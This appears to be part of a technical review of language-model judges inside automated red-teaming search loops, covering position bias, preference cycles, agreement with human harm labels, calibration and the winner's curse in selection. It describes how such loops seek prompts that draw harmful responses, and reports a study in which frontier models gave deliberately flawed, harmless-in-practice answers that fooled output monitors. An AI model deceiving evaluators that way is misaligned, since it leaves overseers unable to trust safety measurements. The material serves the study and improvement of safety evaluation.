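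The low rate of strict cycles doesn't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo is a good judge. On more than 96% of instructions, reversing the order changed at least one of its three preferences. Averaging the two orders then often gave a result near 50%, which counted as a tie. Xu and colleagues suspect that when they stopped counting these results as ties, other fixed biases, such as a preference for length, decided the outcome. Such a bias can keep the cycle rate low, since a judge that ranked responses purely by length would never produce a cycle.

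Position bias also accounted for most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. When it compared the three most similar chatbots, its preferences were the same in both orders for 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions had a violation. The other instructions had 67 violations.

Asking the judge to reason before answering raised the number of instructions unaffected by order from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number with strict cycles from 23 to 47. A team that chose its judge's prompt for swap consistency alone could therefore end up with more cycles.

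Cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions to compare whole models. They found none among 20 models when they called the judge twice with the two responses in each order. When they used one call with the responses in a random order, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Smaller departures from a single scale still affected rankings based on one fixed opponent. Only a fifth of the models kept the same rank whichever opponent Xu and colleagues used. Their ranking agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena when they fitted Bradley-Terry scores to a round-robin tournament, in which every model met every other. With a correction for length, the Spearman correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same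 order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. Some of this gain may come from the larger number of comparisons, since 20 models make 190 pairs.

### Training a judge on consistent verdicts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to make judges more transitive by cleaning their training data. They collected pairwise verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max and looked for groups of answers in which a chain of wins or ties led from every answer to every other. They ranked the answers in each group by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that contradicted that ranking, about 20% of the data. Then they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rest.

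On average, 50.5% of answers fell into circular groups when this model was the judge, compared with 64.3% for a model trained on all the data. Removing a random 20% of the data did not have a similar effect. These percentages look much worse than those of Xu and colleagues because they are percentages of answers, not triads. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that the last beats the first, only 5 of the 35 triads are circular, but all seven answers belong to one circular group.

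Agreement with people rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. Training on transitive verdicts made the judge more consistent but barely more accurate.

### Why a ranking tolerates close-pair errors

Judges can look much less consistent than their rankings are. Brocai and Becker had six small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemma 3 models, compare 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. Each pair was judged in both orders and counted as a tie if the verdict changed. For every judge, the rate of strict cycles on both sets rounded to zero at one decimal place.

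All the violations they recorded involved ties. In the most common type, A tied with B and B with C, but A beat C. This occurred in 4% to 29% of triads, depending on the judge and the texts. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. They also cite *TrustJudge* (2025), where ties accounted for 85% to 90% of violations. Studies that report "circular" verdicts may include cases with ties. TrustJudge's definition, for example, covers A beating B and B beating C while A and C tie.

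The two-order procedure makes strict cycles rare even when the judge answers at random. Such a judge would tie on half of all pairs, and only about 3% of triads would be strict cycles, compared with 25% under single verdicts. The absence of cycles is still a good result, but it doesn't show that a red-teaming loop acting on single verdicts would also avoid them.

Brocai and Becker then checked which kind of consistency predicted an accurate ranking, using people's ratings as the standard. Swap consistency on the pairs that people rated furthest apart had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.25 for the closest pairs and −0.61 for the rate of transitivity violations, and neither was statistically significant. The study had only 12 data points (six judges on two sets of texts), so it could have missed moderate effects.

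In an extreme case, the smallest Gemma model kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs of readability texts when the order of the two texts changed, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69 respectively.

Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a wrong verdict on a close pair hardly changes the fit, while one on a distant pair distorts the scale. Random errors on close pairs also average out when each item takes part in many comparisons. In a simulation, all their judges agreed with people 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The judges whose disagreements were concentrated on distant pairs produced much worse rankings.

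### Why a search may not

This argument may offer little reassurance about a search loop. This is an inference from how the loop works, because Brocai and Becker tested only rankings of fixed texts. A ranking can tolerate errors on close pairs because it also includes distant pairs and combines many verdicts on each item. Once a loop has found prompts that work, it mostly compares close pairs, and it makes a decision after each comparison. Rainbow Teaming's judge votes four times per comparison, but the loop still doesn't use the result of one comparison to correct another.

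A single mistake reduces harmfulness only slightly. A candidate that is 0.2 units less harmful than the incumbent would win 45% of single comparisons, but once it is accepted, the next candidate has to beat only this weaker response. After ten such replacements in a row, the incumbent would be 2 units less harmful than the original, and the original would win 88% of direct comparisons against it. The loop never makes that comparison, although it is the kind that small judges get right most reliably.

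Ten losses in a row would be unusual if the judge's errors were random and some candidates were better. Cycles are a different problem, because a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair can still lead the search back to where it started.

### A cycle inside the loop

Suppose one cell of the archive holds the prompt that produced the burglary response B, and later candidates produce responses like the other two in the example.

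| Contest | Incumbent | Candidate | Deciding quality | New incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | Specificity | A |
| 2 | A | C | Severity | C |
| 3 | C | B | Offensiveness | B |

After three replacements, each supported by a unanimous vote, the cell holds B again. If every new candidate is equally likely to produce A, B or C, a third of all contests end in a replacement. That makes about 80 replacements over 240 contests, and the cycle would continue indefinitely without making progress. A judge that looked only at severity would make at most two replacements and then keep C.

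A real loop generates new prompts instead of drawing from a set of three, but Rainbow Teaming can still return to an earlier kind of response, because its filter for near-copies compares a candidate only with its parent and the archive doesn't keep discarded prompts. The cycle ends if a candidate is strong in every respect. For example, a response with 5 for severity, 5 for specificity and 4 for offensiveness would beat all three, so none of them could replace it. Cycling is most likely to last when the mutator can't improve one quality without weakening another.

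None of the studies above measured how often judges produce cycles when deciding which of two long responses is more harmful, so it is unclear how common cycles would be in practice.

### Lessons from coevolution

Researchers in evolutionary computing encountered the same problem in coevolution, where programs evolve by competing with one another instead of being scored on a fixed measure. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) calls it intransitive superiority. A population can cycle through the same strategies even though each step looks like an improvement. Watson and Pollack used simple number games to separate a player's perceived performance against its current opponents from its performance on an outside measure.

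In one of these games, each player is a pair of numbers. Two players are compared on the dimension where their numbers are closer, and the higher number wins. So (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), which beats (2, 1), which beats (0, 0). Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, analysed what happens when a program repeatedly makes a random change to a player and keeps the new version if it beats the old one. The red-teaming loop uses the same acceptance rule.

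They proved that the outcome depends on the average of the winning changes. If these changes point mostly in one direction, the player moves that way at a steady average speed, even if the game contains cycles. In the number game above, both numbers tend to rise. If the winning changes cancel out exactly, the player wanders at random. In a deceptive case, the average winning change leads to players that lose to their own ancestors. A harm judge would resemble this case if the small steps it favoured, such as a little more offensiveness at the expense of severity, added up to a response it judged less harmful than the original.

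Funes and Pujals consider exact cancellation very unlikely, which is encouraging for search loops. But their proof assumes unlimited room to move and that the same kinds of change win everywhere. When they confined an intransitive game to a limited space, the program never settled on the best players, even where those existed. Harm within one cell of an archive probably has a practical limit too, so a loop could make progress early in a run and cycle later.

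A common remedy is to test each candidate against a pool of past winners, which coevolution researchers call a hall of fame. In the three-prompt example, A replaces B as before. C then beats A but loses to B, which is now in the pool, so the loop rejects C and keeps A, the least severe of the three. The pool prevents endless replacement, but which prompt survives depends on the order in which candidates arrive. If the cell had started with A, it would have ended with C, and if it had started with C, it would have ended with B.

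Funes and Pujals studied a version in which a new player must beat each of the last N winners. For a simple class of games, they found that this requirement made movement more directed if the winning changes already favoured one direction, but a perfectly balanced game remained a random walk. Other experiments with a hall of fame produced players that were better at beating their own ancestors but sometimes lost to players evolved without one.

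A pool of earlier incumbents can also help detect cycles. If the current incumbent repeatedly loses to an older one in both presentation orders, the replacements between them produced no overall improvement by the judge's own standard. Beating every older incumbent suggests that the judge has been consistent, but it doesn't validate the judgments as measures of harm, because a search that steadily favoured longer or more offensive responses would produce the same result.

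## Agreement with people and calibrated confidence

Consistency checks compare a judge only with itself. Testing whether its verdicts reflect actual harm requires an outside standard, usually human labels. The comparison is fair only if the labelers and the judge answer the same question, and "which response is more harmful?" can mean several things.

### What "more harmful" can mean

A prompt might ask for help with an investment fraud. One response is a page of abuse with no help in it, and another politely sets out a plan that would work. The polite response is less offensive but more useful to a criminal. A response to another prompt might describe a mass poisoning in confident detail but get the facts wrong, so nobody could carry it out.

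| | Abuse, no help | Polite, workable fraud plan | Confident but wrong poisoning plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance: does it do what the prompt asked? | No | Yes | Appears to |
| Severity: how bad is the harm it describes? | Low | Medium | High |
| Usefulness: how much would it help a wrongdoer? | Not at all | A lot | Not at all |
| Offensiveness: how insulting or hateful is it? | Very | Not at all | Slightly |

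Severity, usefulness and offensiveness each put a different response first. A judge following Rainbow Teaming's instructions could defend choosing any of the three.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 265,000 questions and answers with safety labels. Its guidelines are more definite, grading severity by who suffers and what it takes to respond. Minor harm causes slight discomfort that people can deal with themselves. Moderate harm may injure or even kill individuals and needs professional or government intervention, while severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. In the paper's examples, a verbal attack on one person is minor and a false investment scheme with large losses is moderate, so the polite fraud plan would rank above the abuse. Under the guidelines, accuracy and detail also make a dangerous answer worse.

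No definition of harm will suit everyone. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that ethical norms differ between communities, and that a widely used set of test prompts includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They recommend testing only content that most developers consider harmful. That makes yes-or-no labels fairer, but it doesn't settle how to rank two responses that everyone considers harmful.

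### Success rates without a success criterion

The same vagueness affects the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare these rates without defining what they measure. They separate the success criterion, which specifies what counts as undesirable behaviour, from the judge, which applies that criterion imperfectly. Even a precise criterion can lack construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. For example, counting responses that contain the word "hibiscus" would be precise and easy, but would not measure safety.

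Two success rates may also measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method could use 392 responses per prompt, and the second only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, they sent unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each and found a success rate of 83%. An earlier study reported 88% for its best attack on the same prompts and model, though with a somewhat different judge.

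Even with a clear criterion and equal numbers of tries, a judge's errors can create a false difference. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of harmful responses caught) × α + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each respond harmfully 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target and attack method. Their criticism doesn't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since a developer can read each example and decide whether it matters.

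Real evaluators differ by similar amounts. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used classifiers label about 5.3 million responses and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across target models.

### Responses that only sound harmful

One of those classifiers came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024. They wanted to deal with "empty" jailbreaks, which get past a target's refusal but produce vague or useless content, so they score how specific and convincing a response is as well as whether the target refused.

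A specific and convincing response can still be wrong. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) found that some frontier models of the time answered harmful requests with text that sounded dangerous but contained subtle errors or was harmless in practice. This tendency varied unpredictably, even between models from the same family, and more capable models were better at writing such answers. The answers fooled every monitor tested on the models' outputs, but linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected them reliably.

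The judge in a red-teaming loop also works from the text alone. It could choose an elaborate plan that would fail over a rough one that would work, and the loop would then keep prompts that draw out false answers. A developer might wrongly conclude that the target was giving dangerous help. Asking the judge about usefulness instead of harm in general would make the question clearer, but the judge would still need to know whether the plan works, which may take an expert or an experiment to find out.

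Ji and colleagues' guidelines classify questions as unsuitable for annotation if they need expert knowledge of fields such as coding, finance or physics. Agreement on the remaining questions therefore can't show whether ordinary annotators can rank technical instructions by how dangerous they are.

### How far people agree

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked responses to the same prompt separately for safety and for helpfulness. They agreed with one another on 66.5% of safety comparisons and 69% of helpfulness comparisons, but on 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference instead. People agreed more when the question was narrower, which is a reason to ask a judge to compare one kind of harm at a time.

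Human disagreement limits how well any judge can score. Suppose that every pair has a majority answer, which any one person gives with probability q. Two people then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

and 66.5% agreement implies that q is about 79%. A judge that always gave the majority answer would match one person's label only 79% of the time.

The limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. If people all agreed on a third of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two people would agree 67% of the time, and no judge could match a single person's label more often than that. So a judge that matches 66% of single labels could be almost perfect or have plenty of room to improve. Collecting several labels for each pair would show which, because an evaluator could then tell which pairs people agree on and which they split on.

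Ji and colleagues report much higher agreement, between 82% and 88% for every pairing of crowdworkers, quality checkers, managers, researchers and GPT-4. But the annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis before giving their own, so the judgments are not independent. The paper also doesn't report agreement separately for comparisons and single labels.

Collecting more labels reduces random error but doesn't determine whose standard of harm to use. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings from 104 people who each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The majority disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Random mistakes would not be so one-sided, so the experts were probably applying a stricter standard.

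An expert and a member of the public could rank the conversations identically by harm even if one of them had a stricter standard for calling a conversation unsafe. The DICES results therefore show how much yes-or-no labels depend on who gives them, but they don't directly estimate how much people disagree about which of two conversations is more harmful.

### Testing judges against human labels

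Safety evaluations usually use a single label, safe or unsafe, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). Many tests of judges use the same kind of label, and the percentage of matching labels can be misleading if one label is much more common than the other.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge matched one author's safety-risk labels on 72.2% of 54 outputs, less than the 79.6% it would have matched by always giving the most common label. The judge did not match the author's label on any of the 11 outputs that the author had labelled as risky.

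Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa was 0.14. For comparison, *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 among people who labelled prompts as harmful or not. Many of those prompts were borderline cases that an automatic classifier had got wrong.

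Forced comparisons largely prevent a judge from scoring well by always giving the most common label, because if the order is random, always picking the first response is right only about half the time. A test set can still be too easy if most pairs contain one refusal and one harmful answer, since a judge can then score highly without being able to rank two harmful answers.

A model can be better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones than at ranking responses by harm. Dai and colleagues trained a "cost model" on the crowdworkers' labels to score each response for harm. On test data, it classified 85% to 96% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe, but ranked only 70% to 76% of pairs correctly. Since people often disagreed about the pairs, some of the apparent ranking errors probably reflect noise in the labels.

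The cost model also has a zero point, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry scale lacks. During training, Dai and colleagues compared each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a score of 0. Unsafe responses should score above 0 and safe ones below, so a response with score C is unsafe with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−C)). Ji and colleagues later found that the zero of such a model matched the point where people's safety grades changed from unsafe to safe.

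Severity is harder to recognise than the presence of harm. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on their own data caught 94% of unsafe answers, but correctly graded the severity of only 47% of those with minor harm and 64% of those with severe harm. When a red-teaming loop's archive already consists of unsafe responses, selection depends on judging severity.

Direct tests of general-purpose language models on pairwise judgments of harm seem to be much rarer than tests on yes-or-no labels. In one such pairwise test, by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, the lowest agreement with people was 62%. That isn't far below the 66.5% agreement among Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers, but the two figures come from different tasks, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant allowed ties.

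### What calibration means

Agreement measures how often a judge is right overall, and calibration is about whether its confidence shows which verdicts to trust. A judge is calibrated if 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

An evaluator checks the judge's calibration by grouping its verdicts by confidence and calculating the accuracy of each group. In this invented example, the judge has compared 400 pairs with known right answers.

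| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 54 | 54% | 1 point |
| 75% | 100 | 62 | 62% | 13 points |
| 95% | 200 | 154 | 77% | 18 points |

A reliability diagram plots a judge's accuracy against its confidence. This judge's points fall below the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, so it is overconfident. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of verdicts, is 12.5 percentage points.

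Calibration and accuracy are different properties. A judge that chose at random and always reported 50% confidence would be calibrated but useless. The judge in the table is overconfident, but its confidence is still informative because it is right more often when it is more confident. An evaluator could correct the overconfidence by treating 95% as 77% and 75% as 62%, without changing any verdicts.

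A judge's calibration depends on whether its choices are compared with the majority's choice or with one person's label. Suppose a judge identifies the majority's choice 95% of the time, and any one person agrees with the majority 79% of the time. The judge would then match only about 76% of individual labels. A confidence of 95% would be correct for predicting the majority's choice but much too high for predicting one person's.

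A correction may also stop working when the responses change. Beyer and colleagues warn that attacks can produce responses unlike anything in a judge's training data. Eiras and colleagues found that rewriting harmful responses as stories tripled the share that one classifier missed. If a judge's accuracy falls but its confidence does not, the judge becomes overconfident. The responses used to check calibration should therefore come from the search itself.

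### Where the confidence comes from

One measure of the judge's confidence is the probability it assigns to each possible answer, which some providers make available. Position bias affects these probabilities too, so an evaluator needs to average the log-odds from both orders of the pair.

Answer probabilities are less useful if the judge reasons before it answers. The judge may have already picked a winner in its written reasoning, which can push the probability of that answer close to 100%. In another run, it might pick the other response with a probability just as high.

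An evaluator can estimate confidence by asking the same question many times and using the share of calls that each response wins. The estimate is rough unless there are many calls. With ten calls and a true share of 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. More importantly, the share measures repeatability, not accuracy. This method would have assigned 100% confidence to the verdicts of Shaik and colleagues' judges, which always repeated their verdicts but were often wrong.

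The judge can also state its confidence as a percentage. This takes only one call and no access to the model's internals, but the percentage is just text the model generated. Whichever method a team uses, it needs comparisons with known answers to measure how often the judge is right when its confidence is 90%.

### Correcting judges with a few human comparisons

Human comparisons are expensive, so *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of them with many verdicts from several language models. It uses "calibration" in a slightly different sense, to mean adjusting the models' scores to fit people's preferences.

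The method first fits a Bradley-Terry model to each judge's verdicts, with a separate order effect for each judge. It then finds the ranking direction that the judges have in common. If μ_i is the consensus score of item i, the simplest version assumes that people's scores are

s_i = c · μ_i,

and uses the human comparisons to estimate the single number c. If the judges' consensus puts two items 2 units apart, it predicts that the stronger one will win 88% of comparisons. With c = 0.5, the gap shrinks to 1 unit and the prediction to 73%.

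Estimating one number takes far less data than estimating a score for every item. With N items and n human comparisons, the expected log loss (a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities) exceeds its minimum by roughly (N − 1)/(2n) from human data alone, and by 1/(2n) + Δ with the judges' help. Δ is the error that remains because the consensus differs from people's preferences. For 20 items, the judges reduce the expected error as long as nΔ is below 9, so Δ must be below 0.09 with 100 human comparisons and below about 0.003 with 3,200. An adaptive version of DIAL therefore relies more on the human data when those data show that the consensus is wrong.

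Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts on three sets of general chatbot comparisons. On the largest set, human comparisons alone gave finite scores in every trial only when there were at least 800. DIAL produced rankings close to people's with far fewer human comparisons. When nearly all pairs appeared in the same order, the methods that ignored order became much less accurate, while DIAL remained stable.

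None of these tests concerned harm. A positive c stretches or shrinks the judges' scale without changing the order, so it can't correct a mistake that all the judges share, such as treating apologetic responses as safer. The adaptive version can change the order, but it needs enough human comparisons to reveal the mistake.

DIAL would be difficult to run inside a search loop because its items were whole chatbots, each compared many times, whereas a new candidate is usually compared only with the incumbent. A team could instead estimate the order effect and c on a sample of archived responses, then use both to correct later verdicts.

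### When a search needs calibrated confidence

If a loop uses only which response won, the judge's verdicts need to be accurate, but its confidence doesn't need to be calibrated. Lowering the judge's confidence from 95% to 77% leaves the same response ahead, so the loop makes the same replacement.

Calibration matters once actions in the loop depend on the judge's confidence. Suppose a team accepts replacements without a second check when the judge is at least 90% confident, expecting at most 10% of them to be wrong. With the overconfident judge in the table, 23% would be wrong.

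Overconfidence also makes a loop stop collecting verdicts too soon. Suppose two responses are equally likely to be the worse one at first, and two independent verdicts pick the same response as worse with 95% confidence each. The combined odds appear to be 361 to 1, but if each verdict is right 77% of the time, they are only about 11 to 1. They are lower still if the second verdict repeats the first one's mistake.

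Fitted scores have the same weakness. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 95% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 2.9 units, while a 77% chance corresponds to 1.2. A team that fitted scores to the judge's raw confidence would greatly overestimate the differences in harm and could mistake a series of close comparisons for steady progress.

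## What selection does to random judging errors

Random errors tend to cancel out when averaging many measurements, but not when picking the highest one. The highest measurement is more likely than the others to contain an error in its favour, so the candidate that looks best is, on average, overrated. This effect, called the winner's curse, arises even if the judge has no bias towards any kind of response.

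### Why the winner is usually overrated

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the effect in business decisions. In one example, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

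Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this happens in general. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate must therefore be at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. It falls to 0.54 when the three values are one standard deviation of the error apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The figures in the original article were too low. The winner's curse is therefore strongest among responses of similar harmfulness.

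A formula gives the expected size of the effect. Suppose the true harmfulness of candidates follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each test adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance v. The observed scores then have a variance of 1 + v, and their covariance with the true scores is 1. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the line that best predicts true scores from observed ones. For normal variables, this line is also the exact average:

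E[true | observed] = observed / (1 + v).

If the error varies as much as the candidates' true scores (v = 1), a candidate with an observed score of 2 has an expected true score of 1, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. The expected true score is 1.6 when v = 0.25 and 0.4 when v = 4.

Selection still helps. If a program picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates with v = 1, the winner's true score averages 1.09, compared with 0 for a random pick. The winner's observed score averages 2.18, so half of the apparent gain comes from random judging error.

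Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change which candidate wins. But scores based on fewer tests should shrink more, which can change the winner when some candidates have had more tests than others. A candidate that scores 1.5 in a single test with v = 1 has an expected true score of 0.75. An incumbent that averages 1.0 over four such tests has an error variance of 0.25, so its expected true score is 0.8, and a program should keep it despite its lower observed score.

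### How many replacements are improvements

The winner's curse also affects pairwise judging. There is no score to shrink, but some accepted candidates are not really better than the incumbent. Suppose 10% of candidates are better and the judge is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, the judge accepts 80 of the 100 better ones and wrongly accepts 180 of the 900 worse ones. Only 80 of the 260 accepted candidates, or 31%, are improvements.

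A majority vote over three verdicts with independent errors raises the judge's accuracy to 89.6% and the share of improvements to 49%. If the three verdicts are always right or wrong together, the share stays at 31%.

| Candidates truly better than the incumbent | Accepted, one verdict | Improvements among those accepted, one verdict | Improvements among those accepted, three independent verdicts |
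|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| 10% | 26% | 31% | 49% |
| 5% | 23% | 17% | 31% |
| 1% | 21% | 4% | 8% |

As a search improves, fewer new candidates are better than the incumbent, which moves the loop to lower rows of the table. The judge's accuracy stays the same, but eventually most of the replacements it approves are mistakes. This is hard to detect from the acceptance rate, because the rate never falls below 20%.

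The table treats every mistake alike, but judges are more often wrong about close pairs, where a mistake matters less. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this. Suppose the latent harm scores of a cell's candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 throughout the run, and one verdict decides each contest. Under the "winner stays on" rule, the time a response with score s spends as incumbent is proportional to exp(s). The incumbent's score then settles into a distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With a perfect judge, it would average about 2.8 after 240 challengers.

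The noisy loop therefore stops improving while about 24% of new candidates are still better than the incumbent. It keeps finding better prompts but loses them at the same rate. A real search can do better if its candidates improve along with their parents.

### Luck in the response and luck in the verdict

A prompt can win a contest by luck in two ways. The target may happen to give an unusually harmful response, or the judge may overrate an ordinary one. Collecting more verdicts on the same response reduces only the second kind of luck.

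Suppose that prompts differ in average harmfulness with a variance of 1, that responses to the same prompt vary around its average with a variance of 1, and that each verdict adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Treating verdicts as scores for simplicity, the shrinkage formula gives the share of a prompt's observed lead that is real on average:

| Test | Error variance | Real share of the lead |
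|---|---|---|
| One response, one verdict | 2 | 33% |
| One response, four verdicts | 1.25 | 44% |
| Four responses, one verdict each | 0.5 | 67% |

Rainbow Teaming collects four verdicts on one response. Collecting one verdict on each of four responses would take three more calls to the target but give more information about the prompt.

Random errors in the verdict also affect selection for less time than luck in the response does. The judge gives a new verdict whenever a challenger arrives, so a weak response that won through a random error will probably lose before long. The loop keeps reusing the stored text, so any luck in the response remains.

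Suppose prompt A draws a refusal nine times out of ten and detailed criminal instructions the tenth time, while prompt B draws a moderately harmful answer every time. If A draws the instructions in its only test, it takes the cell, and even a judge that makes no errors will then reject B. A developer who runs A again will usually see a refusal. A single prompt like A has only a 10% chance of drawing the instructions in one test, but if 30 challengers behave like A, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them will.

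### Lucky incumbents in quality-diversity search

Researchers who use MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind Rainbow Teaming's archive, found the same problem in simulated robots. A robot's controller can perform well once because of a favourable starting position or a faulty sensor reading. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, point out that MAP-Elites never retests archived controllers, so it keeps those that were lucky in their only test. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly reports that stored solutions performed worse than their archived scores.

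Flageat and Cully compared seven search methods on four simulated robot tasks. After each run, they tested every stored controller another 512 times and used the median results to rebuild the archive. Plain MAP-Elites had overestimated its controllers more than any other method had. On a task with a walking robot, it ended up with a worse archive than a program that generated every controller at random. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing slight variations of the same controller until one scores well by chance. Red-teaming loops also rewrite successful prompts, and a filter for near-copies doesn't stop different wordings of one idea from each getting a chance at a lucky score.

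If the archive stores scores, the problem can grow over time. Only a better or even luckier controller can replace one that has a lucky score (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025, *Extract-QD Framework*).

Flageat and Cully found that testing every candidate several times can hinder the search. At the smallest budget, repeated testing did worse than plain MAP-Elites. With the same total number of tests, the program can try fewer candidates. It also rejects controllers that work only occasionally, although these could be useful parents. In red teaming, a prompt that succeeds once in five tries could likewise be the starting point for one that always succeeds.

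Deep-Grid, introduced in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020), was the best method on three of the four tasks. It keeps several controllers in each cell and lets a new one replace any of them, even a better one, so a controller that scored well by luck can't hold its place indefinitely. On the hardest task, controlling a four-legged robot, re-testing only the stored controllers worked better.

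Flageat and colleagues later proposed a method that retests stored solutions. Out of every 128 tests, it uses 96 on new candidates and 32 on solutions already in the archive, and it combines each new result with the earlier ones. On standard benchmarks, it matched or outperformed the best existing methods.

### A study of loops that keep whatever scores better

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each loop starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model sees four mistakes made under the current instruction and writes four new versions of it. The loop scores the new versions on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction.

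Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions that the loops never used. They call the difference between the two scores "inflation". They wrote down their hypotheses for the main study in advance. In that study, small Qwen2.5 models sorted questions into 50 types (TREC), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) or solved school maths problems (GSM8K).

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
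|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The figures are percentage points averaged over eight runs. A larger selection set greatly reduced inflation but clearly improved the real gain only on TREC. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy did not improve.

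True improvements also became rare, as the accept-step calculation assumes. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of new versions beat the current one on the held-out questions, depending on the model and task.

A variant of the shrinkage formula predicted how much of the best version's lead over the other new versions would be real. With 16 questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%. Across nine settings and a range of set sizes, the predicted share was off by 6 percentage points on average. The error fell to 3 points when Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the actual spread of effects, which included a few disastrous rewrites.

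The loop's acceptance step can add to the bias. Suppose a new version is worse than the current one by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The loop adopts it only if the error in its favor is larger than that difference, and in those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations.

Because the loop reuses its selection set, an instruction that scored well by luck keeps its inflated score, and later versions have to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It can keep a good instruction from being replaced by a worse version that gets slightly lucky, but it can also block real improvements.

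The results are consistent with lock-in but don't prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gain from replacing an instruction that had won on the same set was 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh questions. In exploratory runs, the share of new versions that scored above the current one fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20, while the share that did better on held-out questions fell only from 50% to 16%. But most of these late improvements were under 1.8 points, about the margin of error of the held-out test, so the loops may have missed little.

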